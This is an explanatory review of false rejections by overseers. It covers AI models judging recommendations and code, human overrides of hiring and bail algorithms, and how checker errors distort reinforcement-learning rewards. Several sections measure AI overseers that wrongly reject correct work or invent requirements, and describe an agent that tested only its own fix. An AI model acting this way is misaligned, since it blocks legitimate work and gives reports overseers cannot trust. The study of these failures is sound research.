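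In one task, a user wants the best French restaurant in Nashville, with low prices, good food and good service. The overseer sees four restaurants with their price tiers, seven excerpts from customer reviews and an assistant's recommendation. The assistant recommends Le Sel, which meets all three criteria, in the correct version and Chateau West, which is too expensive, in the flawed one. The researchers told each overseer that the assistant was sometimes wrong and asked it to verify claims against the evidence before deciding.

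They then varied the trace while keeping the recommendation and the reviews the same. Trials had either no trace, a four-step summary, or a seven-step walkthrough with a claim that each criterion had been checked in turn. The longest trace also included a claim that one criterion had been re-examined. In the flawed versions, the restaurant failed that criterion, so the claim was false. The researchers also varied the tags on the review excerpts. Every tag gave the excerpt's topic and whether it was positive or negative, but the tags named the restaurant in only half of the trials. Each overseer judged every combination three times, which produced 4,551 usable judgments.

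These are the combined results for the trials without restaurant names:

| Trace | Flawed recommendations rejected | Correct recommendations rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.42 | −0.94 |
| Summary | 99% | 50% | 2.25 | −1.12 |
| Walkthrough | 100% | 60% | 2.66 | −1.59 |
| Walkthrough with extra check | 100% | 60% | 2.68 | −1.58 |

The overseers caught nearly every error regardless of the trace, and in 98% of these cases they named the criterion that the restaurant had failed. The walkthrough eliminated the few remaining misses but raised false rejections by 21 percentage points, which is worthwhile only if a missed error is about 15 times as harmful as a false rejection.

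The researchers conclude that longer traces made the overseers more suspicious without affecting their sensitivity (d'). The rise in false rejections is clear, but the evidence on sensitivity is thin because the overseers missed so few flawed recommendations. They missed about four of 285 without a trace and none with the walkthrough. If they had still missed four with the walkthrough, d' would have fallen from 2.4 to about 1.9.

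The effect also varied greatly between models. Qwen3-Next-80B wrongly rejected 58% of correct recommendations with no trace and 96% with the longest one. The rates for two Claude Opus models rose from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37%, but neither trend was statistically significant. The three models that were strongly affected all have openly available weights, and the other two come from the same company, so the experiment can't show what makes an overseer resistant.

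It is also unclear which feature of the traces caused the effect. The researchers attribute it to the claims of checking rather than length, since the longest trace was no worse than the second longest. But those two differ by only one step, and the large increase came between the summary and the much longer walkthrough. A better test would compare the walkthrough with equally long text that doesn't claim to have verified anything.

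### Evidence without a name

One of the seven excerpts in the Nashville task complains about a poor meal that cost $80 for two. Without a name on the tag, it could be about any of the four restaurants. The overseer can still compare prices using the list, but it cannot confirm that the food at Le Sel is good. If it rejects Le Sel for this reason, the rejection is false but arguably justified, because its instructions were to verify claims against the evidence. Companies can create the same problem by accident, for example with a dashboard that groups all complaints about price in one panel and omits the name of the business.

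Adding the names cut false rejections substantially. The table shows the share of correct recommendations that the three susceptible models rejected.

| Overseer | No names, no trace | No names, longest trace | Names, no trace | Names, longest trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 58% | 96% | 25% | 65% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 53% | 75% | 26% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 37% | 58% | 5% | 30% |

However, the longest trace raised false rejections at least as much with names as without them. The increase was 40 points with names and 38 without for Qwen, 28 and 22 for MiniMax, and 25 and 21 for Gemma. Something other than missing names must therefore explain the trace's effect.

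### Treating "not confirmed" as "wrong"

The overseers had to give a reason for each decision, and two AI judges categorized the reasons for all 934 false rejections. Two people who categorized a sample of 103 mostly agreed with the judges. The counts below are approximate because they are calculated from the average of the two judges' percentages.

| Stated reason for rejecting a correct recommendation | Without names | With names |
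|---|---|---|
| Can't tell which restaurant the evidence is about | 360 | 0 |
| No review confirms that the restaurant meets a criterion | 60 | 170 |
| A review contains evidence against the restaurant | 170 | 160 |
| Other | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 592 | 342 |

When the names were missing, about 60% of false rejections cited the lack of a link between the evidence and the restaurant. Adding the names eliminated this reason, but total false rejections fell by only 42% because rejections for lack of confirmation nearly tripled. Some overseers apparently rejected the same recommendations as before and gave a different reason. A model's stated reason is therefore a poor guide to how many false rejections a remedy will prevent.

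An overseer that rejects for lack of confirmation treats an unconfirmed claim as a false one. If no review mentions the service at Le Sel, for instance, it concludes that the recommendation fails. The chance of a false rejection grows with the number of things to confirm. If the reviews explicitly confirm each criterion 80% of the time, independently, such an overseer would reject 49% of correct recommendations with three criteria. The researchers suggest that a detailed trace has a similar effect, because each claimed step is one more thing to verify. When names were present, rejections for lack of confirmation did increase with trace length for Qwen and MiniMax.

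The third kind of reason is harder to interpret. Real restaurants get mixed reviews, so one bad review of a restaurant that meets the criteria overall is still evidence against it. Some of these rejections may therefore come from a stricter standard than the answer key's.

Looking for low confidence wouldn't reveal the false rejections made by Qwen, the worst overseer. Its average confidence was 94.4 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one. Gemma's confidence was 15.7 points lower when it wrongly rejected than when it rightly accepted, and one Opus model's was 13.7 points lower. These gaps may be less useful than they look, because someone deciding which rejections to double-check needs to know how confidence differs between wrong and correct rejections.

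All the tasks were about restaurants, and the evidence against a flawed recommendation was always on the screen. The experiment therefore shows that a trace doesn't make these overseers ignore evidence in front of them, but a persuasive trace might still help hide an error that is harder to see.

No people judged the 19 tasks, so we can only loosely compare the AI overseers with human ones. In Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiments, people became more likely to agree with the AI when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, while the susceptible AI overseers became more likely to reject work when they saw a trace. But DeepMind's participants saw quotes and arguments about the claim, whereas the traces contained little more than assertions that someone had checked. People might also become suspicious of such assertions.

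### False rejections in hardware review

Chip designers write code that specifies how data moves through a circuit at each clock tick. They check this code by simulation, which is expensive, so a cheaper review by an AI model is attractive. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) tested 12 models on 114 pairs of modules written in the hardware language Verilog. The modules in each pair had the same specification, but only one passed its simulation tests. AI code generators had produced 97 of the buggy modules by mistake, and engineers had inserted the bugs in the other 17. Each model saw the specification and one module at a time, and judged the module without running it.

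The table shows five of the 12 models, with d' and c derived from their error rates.

| Model | Buggy modules accepted | Correct modules rejected | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3.5% | 1.8% | 3.9 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.9% | 5.3% | 4.0 | −0.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.5% | 28.9% | 2.4 | −0.63 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.8% | 58.8% | 1.9 | −1.16 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.3% | 41.2% | 0.9 | −0.21 |

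Eleven of the models missed at most 3.5% of the bugs, but false rejection rates ranged from 2% to 59%. All 12 together made 325 false rejections and missed 59 bugs, a ratio of 5.5 to one. Llama alone missed 30 of those bugs, and without it the ratio is 9.6 to one. Half the modules in the test were buggy. If only one in ten were, the error rates of all 12 models together would produce about 50 false rejections for every missed bug.

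GPT-4.1 rejects correct modules partly because it needs much less evidence of a bug than Claude Haiku 5.5 does, and partly because it is much worse at telling correct modules from buggy ones. Even with its threshold at the midpoint, an overseer with a d' of 1.9 would misjudge about 17% of correct modules and about 17% of buggy ones.

Mahmud found three recurring causes of false rejections:

- Models misapplied the rules of the language. Gemini 3.8 Flash, for example, was 98% confident that a calculation would lose data because its input was only four bits wide. Verilog widens the input to match the eight-bit destination, so nothing gets lost.
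- Models invented requirements about matters such as timing, the way a circuit resets or coding conventions.
- Models objected to legal constructs, especially ones that newer versions of the language allow and older ones don't.

All 12 models rejected one module that was labeled correct, but they had good reason to, because the reference circuit contradicted a table in its specification. The simulation tests had not caught this.

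A model that rejects readily will also catch some bugs by accident. GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 both rejected a module that reset itself at the wrong time, but they objected to a valid code construct and didn't mention the reset. Mahmud had AI judges examine the explanations for all 1,309 correct rejections, and they judged that 94% of the explanations identified the real defect. Llama was again the exception. It rejected 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explained only 41% of them.

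### Writing the reason before the verdict

A language model writes its answer in order, and each word depends on the words before it. Mahmud's standard format put the verdict before a short reason, so models without a separate reasoning stage had to give a verdict before writing any analysis. In 15 responses, a model gave one verdict and then reached the opposite one in its explanation. For example, GPT-4.1 mini rejected a correct module and then wrote, "The initial assessment of buggy is incorrect. The code is correct," but the recorded verdict was still a rejection.

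Mahmud therefore tried putting the reason first and telling the models to trace the circuit's behaviour step by step. To separate the two changes, the experiment tested each of them alone on the three models that had benefited most: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemma 4 31B. Their averages were:

| Output format | Correct modules rejected | Buggy modules accepted | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict first | 50% | 3% | 74% |
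| Verdict first, with step-by-step tracing | 51% | 3% | 72% |
| Reason first | 28% | 9% | 81% |
| Reason first, with step-by-step tracing | 18% | 9% | 87% |

Tracing after the verdict didn't help, although it made the answers about three times as long. Putting the reason before the verdict nearly halved false rejections, and adding tracing then reduced them further.

The models also missed more bugs, so part of the improvement is a change in criterion. When they gave the reason first but did no tracing, only Gemma became clearly better at telling correct modules from buggy ones. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini were no more sensitive than before and had mainly become more willing to accept modules. With both changes, sensitivity rose for all three models, but GPT-4.1 mini missed 14% of bugs, up from 3%. A team that adopts the new format should measure both false rejections and missed bugs. Models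 that already reason at length gained little from the format. Claude Haiku 5.5 stayed at 97.4% accuracy, and its false rejections rose from two modules to four.

Taking a majority vote over several answers from the same model did not help. Mahmud drew five answers per module from each of three models, and accuracy stayed the same or fell by up to 1.3 points. A vote can correct a mistake only if the model usually gets that module right. If a model had an independent 30% chance of wrongly rejecting a correct module each time, a majority of five votes would lower the rate to 16%, but voting would change nothing if the model rejected the same 30% of modules every time. GPT-5.4 was close to the second case, rejecting 28.9% of correct modules with one answer and 29.8% with five. Each model gave five identical votes on 93–94% of the modules.

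### Correct Python programs

The best-known evidence that AI overseers reject correct work comes from software. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models a written requirement and a short Python program, and asked whether the program met the requirement. In all three versions of the task, the model first answered yes or no. The simplest version required nothing more, the second also required an explanation, and the fullest required a model that answered no to explain why and then fix the program.

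Averaged over the five models and three sets of programs, the false rejection rate was 42% with the simple question and 61% with the fullest one, which also asked for an explanation and a fix. False acceptances fell from 11.5% to 7.9%. The models gave their verdict first, so writing the explanation and fix can't have affected it. But Jin and Chen think that being asked for them leads models to assume that something needs fixing.

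Jin and Chen also classified the reasons for 4,190 false rejections. In nearly half, the overseer claimed a logic error, often without giving an input that would show it. In another 14% it added a requirement, in 13% it claimed a mistake at a boundary (such as "less than" where the program needed "less than or equal to"), and in 12% it misread the requirement. Overseers rarely complained about style or speed. As in the hardware study, some explanations contradicted the verdict. For GPT-4o, 93% of these contradictory explanations supported a program it had just rejected.

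An earlier version of the study, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (Jin and Chen, 2025), tested a prompt that put the analysis first by having the model summarise the requirement, describe what the program does and then compare the two. With this prompt, GPT-4o's false rejection rate on one set of programs fell from 48% to 15%, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate on the same programs did not change. The experiment contained no buggy programs, so it can't show whether the prompt made models accept more of those, as happened in hardware review.

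### Whether the Python results hold for newer models

In November 2026, Farrag repeated the main experiment with six newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 (*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*). Farrag also checked the labels, first with stronger tests and then by looking for inputs on which programs labeled correct would fail.

| Models and labels | False rejections, verdict only | False rejections, with explanation and fix |
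|---|---|---|
| Jin and Chen's five models, original labels | 41.9% | 60.7% |
| Six newer models, original labels | 14.9% | 20.3% |
| Six newer models, labels checked with stronger tests | 10.6% | 16.0% |
| Six newer models, labels corrected by counterexamples | 3.7% | 5.9% |

The effect was in the same direction, with all six models rejecting more programs when they also had to give an explanation and a fix. The proportional increase was 37–51% in Farrag's first three comparisons, similar to the 45% in the original study. But the newer models rejected only about a third as many programs under the same scoring. Farrag can't tell how much of the drop comes from better models, because the settings and instructions also changed.

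Many of the remaining rejections were not mistakes. The original software never ran the tests for one of the three sets of programs, so it passed every program that loaded. After Farrag removed the programs that failed stronger tests, 79 of those still labelled correct were found to fail on valid inputs. In one round of checks on rejected programs, Farrag found 39 new defects, 29 of which at least one AI overseer had already named. The last row of the table is probably somewhat too low, because the search concentrated on programs that an overseer had rejected and would mostly miss defects in programs that every overseer accepted. The fact-checkers' second review in *NewsBench* had the same weakness.

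Label errors also affect Jin and Chen's proposed remedy, a filter that uses the model's own fix as a test. The filter runs both the original program and the fix, and overturns the rejection if they behave the same or if the fix fails where the original works. In their study, this cut false rejections by more than half on every set of programs. When Farrag repeated it, the filter overturned only 62 of 195 false rejections. In another 64 cases, the original and the fix gave different answers to a valid input. The fix's answer matched the requirement in 57 of them, so the original program had been wrongly labelled correct and the filter was right to leave the rejection in place.

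Stronger models did better in the two families that Farrag compared. With the fullest prompt and labels checked by stronger tests, Claude Opus 5.5 rejected 3.8% of correct programs and Claude Haiku 5.5 rejected 18.6%. But a coding agent running GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest public models, rejected 18.2% of the correct programs in one set, about twice the average for the six main models. The agent could run code and did so in 171 of 300 reviews, all of which ended in a rejection. In 168 of these, it replaced the program with its own fix and ran only that, which can show that the fix works but not that the original was broken.

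Haiku's results also show that a single false rejection rate is little guide to how a model behaves in general. Haiku rejected 1.8% of correct hardware modules in one study and, when Farrag asked for only a verdict, 10.8% of the programs counted as correct in another. Its instructions and settings differed between the two studies, and some of the programs counted as correct were in fact defective.

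### Overseers that miss more than they wrongly reject

Other AI overseers mostly err by accepting incorrect work. In *Teaching LLMs Program Semantics via Symbolic Execution Traces* (2026), 14 models judged whether programs had certain properties, such as always coming to a stop. In one typical run, they missed 1,069 violations and raised only 148 false alarms. The most common cause was overlooking the unusual inputs that trigger a violation.

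Shen and colleagues found a similar imbalance when three Claude 5.5 models reviewed 90 AI-written changes to Django, a web framework. Every change had passed the benchmark's ordinary tests, but stronger tests and a check of the labels showed that 55 were wrong. Depending on the model and its effort setting, the overseers accepted 45–78% of the wrong changes and rejected 6–20% of the correct ones.

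These errors were harder to spot than an expensive restaurant on a list with price tiers, but the instructions also mattered. Shen and colleagues told the models to reject a change only for an unmet requirement or a functional defect that matters. In 111 of the 290 reviews that accepted a wrong change, the model described the same defect that the stronger tests had exposed. Some of those decisions are defensible, since an AI judge found that the original request clearly called for the tested behaviour in only six of the 55 cases.

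The false rejections also differed in kind from those in hardware review. In 18 of the 27, the model identified a real defect that the project's official fix shares. Another five concerned real defects outside the request, and only one described a problem that doesn't occur. The models had mostly read the code correctly but applied a stricter standard than the task required.

Raising Claude Opus 5.5's effort setting from low to high reduced the share of wrong changes it accepted from 67% to 45%. It rejected two of the 35 correct changes at every setting, but with so few correct changes, the experiment could easily have missed a rise of a few percentage points in false rejections.

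## What wrong rejections cost when AI is in use

A false rejection replaces a correct output with something else, such as the overseer's own answer, a second attempt by the AI or a delay while someone else reviews it. The most direct harm is a worse decision. People also spend time redoing good work, learn to ignore a checker that objects too often, and miss evidence that would have corrected their opinion of the AI.

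### Accuracy compared with the AI alone

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination scored 0.23 standard deviations below the better of the two alone. It tended to score below the AI when the AI was better alone, and above the person when the person was.

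Most of those experiments used older, non-generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated the evidence to cover generative AI, using AI agents to find the experiments and extract the numbers. The October 2026 version covers 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. But in the 171 results that also tested the AI alone, the combination scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. The margin of error (0.18 to 0.52) includes the earlier figure of 0.23, so it isn't clear that the loss has grown.

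The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular use. The comparison is also slightly biased against the combination, because the better of two measured averages is often better by chance. With 50 measurements in each group and no true differences, chance alone would make the combination look about 0.08 standard deviations worse. The agents may also have misread some papers, since the researchers checked only 30 at each stage themselves.

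Simple arithmetic shows when false rejections are to blame for such losses. Suppose an AI answers yes-or-no questions and a person accepts or rejects each answer. Compared with using the AI alone, the person adds accuracy by rejecting wrong answers and loses it by rejecting correct ones. Accepting a wrong answer changes nothing, because the AI alone would have made the same mistake. If *a* is the AI's accuracy, and H and F are the shares of wrong and correct answers that the person rejects, then:

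change in accuracy = (1 − *a*) × H − *a* × F

If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person rejects half of its wrong answers and 10% of its correct ones, the rejections fix 5 percentage points of errors but add 9, so accuracy falls by 4 points. If a better AI is right 99% of the time and the person's rejection rates stay the same, the rejections fix 0.5 points of errors but add 9.9, so accuracy falls by 9.4 points. In tasks like this, the person and the AI together can do worse than the AI alone only if the person rejects correct answers.

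Not all losses come from wrong rejections. When a team does worse than its human member would have done alone, the person has usually accepted bad advice or stopped checking carefully. In open-ended conversations, the AI may give a poor answer because the person left out relevant information. *AutoAnalysis* doesn't separate these causes, so the figure of 0.35 is not an estimate of the loss from wrong rejections.

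Wrong rejections don't always make people who use AI less accurate than the AI alone. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), people checked whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The AI was more accurate than unaided people on every requirement, and people who used it matched or beat its accuracy on most of them. They adopted most of its correct recommendations and caught most of its mistakes.

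### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Participants in experiments have little at stake, so it helps to look at people who overrule an algorithm in their own jobs. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied 15 firms filling low-skilled service jobs similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms introduced an online test that rated applicants green (most promising), yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. After the test was introduced, 445 managers hired about 91,000 of 400,000 applicants.

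Staff turnover was a persistent problem for these firms. The median worker stayed only 99 days and spent the first weeks in paid training. Hoffman and colleagues therefore measured a hire's quality mainly by how long the person stayed, and found that introducing the test lengthened stays by about 25%.

Hiring a yellow applicant while a green one went unhired counted as an exception, as did hiring a red one while a yellow or green one went unhired. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions that their pool of applicants allowed. Where the exception rate was one standard deviation higher, hires stayed in the job for 6–7% less time. If managers had made exceptions only when they had information the test lacked, those who made more exceptions should have hired better people. The test also lengthened stays less where managers overruled it more, by about 25% at locations with an average exception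 rate but only about 9% where the rate was one standard deviation higher.

Usually nobody finds out how a rejected applicant would have done, but some of these applicants got a job at the same place a few months later. Green applicants whom a manager had first passed over for a yellow one stayed 4% longer than the yellow one, a difference that could be due to chance. When the manager had first chosen a red applicant, the greens hired later stayed 14% longer than the red one, and the yellows 12% longer. Managers also showed no sign of giving up longer stays to get faster workers, since in the firms that recorded output per hour, those who made more exceptions did not hire more productive workers.

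The data do not include job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would appear to have overruled the test. The results held in pools with at least as many green applicants as jobs, where this is less likely. But the managers chose their own exception rates, so the study is not an experiment, and some managers may have made good exceptions that don't show in the average.

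### Judges who overruled a risk score

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) compares individual overseers, in this case 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. An algorithm gave each defendant risk scores and recommended release or detention before trial. The judges' legal task was to release most defendants while keeping misconduct (missing a court date or being rearrested) low. The outcome went against the algorithm in 12% of cases where it recommended release and 54% where it recommended detention, or 18% overall.

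A judge makes a false rejection by detaining, against the algorithm's advice, someone who would have behaved well. Nobody can observe what a detained person would have done if released, so Angelova and colleagues estimated it by comparing judges. The court's rota assigned cases almost at random, which meant that strict and lenient judges saw similar defendants. How defendants behaved when lenient judges released them therefore suggests how those detained by strict judges would have behaved.

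With this information, they estimated how much misconduct there would have been if the algorithm had chosen whom to release. They had the algorithm release as many people as each judge actually did, so a judge doesn't look bad just for being strict or lenient. In signal detection terms, the comparison is closer to a measure of sensitivity than of the criterion.

At the same release rate, the judges' choices led to 2.4 percentage points more misconduct than the algorithm's would have, an increase of 15%. Because the number of releases is the same, each additional released person who misbehaves takes the place of someone who would have behaved well. The judges released about 31,000 people, which implies roughly 750 false rejections, where someone who would have behaved well was in jail because a judge had not followed the algorithm's ranking. This is a rough estimate that applies the average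 to every case.

The judges also differed widely in skill, which the average doesn't show. About 90% of them did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random.

The skilled judges would be hard to identify from their files. They had about as much experience as the others and overrode the algorithm about as often, for defendants who looked similar on paper. They were, however, much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the less skilled judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. A uniform limit on overrides would therefore also block useful overrides.

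Angelova and colleagues counted defendants who could not pay their bail as detained, so in some of the apparent overrides the judge may have expected the defendant to go free. The hiring test and the risk score are also much simpler than current AI, so the two studies are better evidence about how well people choose their overrides than about how often a modern system would be right.

### Correct medical suggestions that people did not use

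*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, by Bean, Payne and colleagues, reports a randomised trial run in 2024 with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Each participant read a medical scenario, such as a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Participants then listed the conditions that might explain it and chose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some consulted one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, typically a web search.

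The chatbots knew much more than they managed to get across.

| Stage | Cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot answers alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Chatbot mentions it while talking to a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant includes it in the final answer | Under 34.5% |

The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of people with a chatbot. People with a chatbot were also no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

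About 26 of the 60 percentage points between the first row and the last were lost before anyone could reject anything. In 16 of 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's first message left out important details. The other 34 points were lost after the chatbot had mentioned a relevant condition. In at least half of the conversations where it mentioned one, the participant's final answer included none.

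Some of these cases may not have been false rejections. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and only 34% of them were relevant, so participants had to choose from a mixed list without a clear verdict. Of the conditions in their final answers, 38.7% were relevant, which is only slightly better than chance. Some participants may have forgotten a suggestion or not realised that it mattered. Others had reason to be sceptical. Two people described nearly the same symptoms of bleeding around the brain, and the chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

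The conversations did contain useful advice. When Bean and colleagues had a language model play the patient and consult the same chatbots, this simulated patient named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Newer chatbots may be better at asking for missing details, which would reduce the first loss. It is less clear that they would reduce the second, which depends on whether people recognise and keep the right suggestion.

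### Rework and ignored objections

When an overseer rejects correct work, someone has to re-examine, defend or redo it. The amount of unnecessary work depends on how much of the original work was correct. The AI code reviewers in Farrag's replication accepted only about 1% of defective programs, and their verdict-only false rejection rate was 10.6%. If they reviewed 1,000 programs, 50 of them defective, they would reject nearly all of the defective programs and about 101 correct ones, so about two thirds of their rejections would be mistaken. At the 3.7% false rejection rate measured with corrected labels, about 40% would still be mistaken.

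People who get many mistaken objections tend to stop paying attention to them. Hospitals call this alarm fatigue. When most alarms on a ward need no action, staff respond more slowly or silence them. Users of AI agents do something similar when they switch off approval prompts.

False rejections can lead to false acceptances in this way. If the developers in the example start ignoring 40% of the objections without working out which ones are sound, about 20 of the 50 defects will get through even though the reviewer still detects them. At most one would get through if the developers took every objection seriously.

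In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of software developers, 54% said that comments from AI reviewers were incomplete at least half the time. 32% attributed incorrect comments to unwritten project knowledge that the AI lacked, and 28% to code or documents outside the change under review. To prevent such mistakes, 55% gave the AI instructions specific to their project or team, 46% gave it access to further code or documentation, and 25% fed human corrections back into its instructions. This work is part of the burden of false rejections, although few organisations would record it that way.

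Companies often judge an AI reviewer by the share of its comments that developers resolve. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) reports a figure of 73.8% at the appliance maker Beko, but warns that closing a comment or applying a suggested edit does not show that anyone repaired a real fault. A developer might change correct code because that is quicker than disputing the comment, and the company's statistics would then count a false rejection as a success.

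### Missing feedback after a rejection

People who reject an AI's work often never find out whether it was right, so experience may not correct their mistaken opinion of it. Suppose 90% of an AI's summaries are accurate, and editors give up on it if at least two of the first five contain errors. About 8% of editors will give up through bad luck. If they then discard its drafts unread, they will never see evidence that would change their minds, even if a later version is right 99% of the time. By contrast, an editor who is too optimistic about a poor tool keeps using it and finds its errors. If developers also train the AI on these editors' verdicts, the mistake can affect what the model learns.

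In *Is Your Machine Better Than You?*, de Véricourt and Gurkan (2023) analyse a less obvious case with a mathematical model. A physician and a machine each judge whether a patient needs a biopsy. The physician makes the final decision, and learns whether the machine was right only if the biopsy goes ahead. The numbers below are invented, but they follow the rules of the model:

- The physician alone would detect 80% of cancers and wrongly suspect 20% of healthy patients.
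- The machine is either better (90% and 10%) or worse (70% and 30%). It is in fact better, but the physician doesn't know this.
- Out of every 100 patients, 10 have cancer. The physician orders a biopsy if the chance of cancer seems to be at least 10%.

If the physician's and the machine's errors are independent, the physician should follow the machine whenever it seems more likely than not to be the better kind, and should otherwise follow their own judgment. These are the average results per 100 patients:

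| | Physician follows the machine | Physician follows own judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Biopsies that find cancer | 9 | 8 |
| Biopsies that find nothing | 9 | 18 |
| Cancers missed | 1 | 2 |
| Physician's opinion of the machine | Falls | Rises |

While the physician follows the machine, only patients the machine recommends for biopsy get one. Finding cancer multiplies the odds that the machine is the better kind by 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3. Finding nothing multiplies them by 0.1/0.3, or a third. Biopsies produce the two results equally often, so the physician's confidence in the machine falls, even though it is performing exactly as a good machine should. Two biopsies in a row that find nothing would lower the physician's confidence that the machine is the better kind from 80% to 31%. The physician never counts the 81 healthy patients the machine correctly cleared, because they didn't get biopsies.

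Once the physician's confidence in the machine drops below 50%, they rely on their own judgment and order biopsies that the machine advised against. Most of these find no cancer. The machine turns out to be right about 23 of the 26 patients who have a biopsy, so the physician's confidence recovers and the cycle begins again. For every 100 patients seen while the physician distrusts the machine, the physician on average misses one more cancer and orders nine more unnecessary biopsies.

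De Véricourt and Gurkan prove that if the machine is better and patients who need action are rare enough, the physician's opinion of the machine never settles. In this example, "rare enough" means up to about a third of patients, provided that the physician's threshold for ordering a biopsy changes to match. If such patients are more common, the physician eventually learns that the machine is better. In the model, the physician may also become permanently convinced that a worse machine is better, if patients who need action are very common.

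This gives a reason, other than dislike of algorithms, why someone might repeatedly overrule a good machine. But the physician in the model overlooks how often the machine recommends a biopsy. The better machine would recommend one for 18 patients in 100 and the worse one for 34, so anyone who counted the recommendations could soon tell which machine they had. Missed cancers also eventually cause symptoms, which would provide some of the missing feedback. The proof applies to people who learn only from the cases they act on, and it doesn't show how closely real physicians resemble them.

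### Which errors leave a record

Overseers also get less feedback about wrong rejections than about wrong approvals. If a judge releases someone who is then arrested again, the arrest leaves a police report and a case file with the judge's name on it. If the judge detains someone who would have caused no trouble, the file looks the same as a dangerous defendant's. Similarly, a defect that a code reviewer lets through can crash a program and lead engineers back to the change that caused it, while a correct change that the reviewer blocks never runs, so engineers don't see it work.

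Angelova and colleagues calculated what they could have concluded about the judges without using the random assignment of cases. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could then be anywhere from 0% to 98%, because the detained defendants might all have behaved well if released, or all have misbehaved. A court with only its ordinary records would face the same uncertainty and could not tell whether its judges' overrides were helping.

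Overseers generally hear much more about their false acceptances than about their false rejections, which gives them a reason to reject more readily than they should. But some false rejections do come to light, as when a passed-over job applicant is hired later, and a false acceptance such as a missed cancer may take years to appear.

The less skilled judges seem to have reacted this way even to other defendants' cases. After hearing a case in which a defendant had been released before trial and then arrested for a serious violent offence, they became much more likely to detain other defendants whom the algorithm rated as low-risk, although the earlier case was almost no evidence about them. Angelova and colleagues found no detectable change in misconduct as a result.

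## What wrong rejections cost in training and testing

Developers also use overseers' verdicts to train AI models, so a false rejection can change how a model answers many later questions. Benchmarks rely on the same kinds of checks, so a false rejection can also make a model look less capable than it is. In both cases, the overseer is often a simple program, usually called a checker or verifier, that compares a maths answer with an answer key or runs code against a set of tests.

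### How a verdict becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts the same problem several times. A checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and the training algorithm makes the rewarded kinds of answer more likely. A common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), scores each attempt against the others in its group:

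advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

A positive advantage makes similar answers more likely in future, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts and two are correct. With a perfect checker, each correct attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If the checker rejects one of the correct attempts, the other gets +2.65 and the rejected one gets −0.38, the same as the six wrong ones, so training makes a correct answer less likely.

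### Errors that don't depend on style

Suppose a checker rejects correct answers with probability a and accepts wrong ones with probability b, whatever the answers look like. A correct answer earns 1 with probability 1 − a and otherwise 0, so its expected reward is 1 − a. A wrong answer's expected reward is b. The difference is:

gap = 1 − a − b

As long as a + b is below 1, correct answers receive more reward on average, so training still favours them, but with a weaker signal. If a + b is 1, the verdicts carry no information, and if it is above 1, training favours wrong answers. Since a is the false rejection rate F and b is 1 − H, the gap is also H − F. In the hardware study, GPT-4.1 rejected 58.8% of correct modules and accepted 1.8% of buggy ones. Those rates would still leave a gap of 0.39.

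In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) tested this by training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on about 10,000 Python problems and reversing some of the verdicts at random. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of a separate set of problems.

| False rejection rate (a) | False acceptance rate (b) | Gap | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
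| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 50% | 50% | 0 | 13.4% |
| 50% | 60% | −0.1 | 0.2% |

The model improved even when the checker rejected 70% of its correct answers, and it collapsed once the gap was slightly negative.

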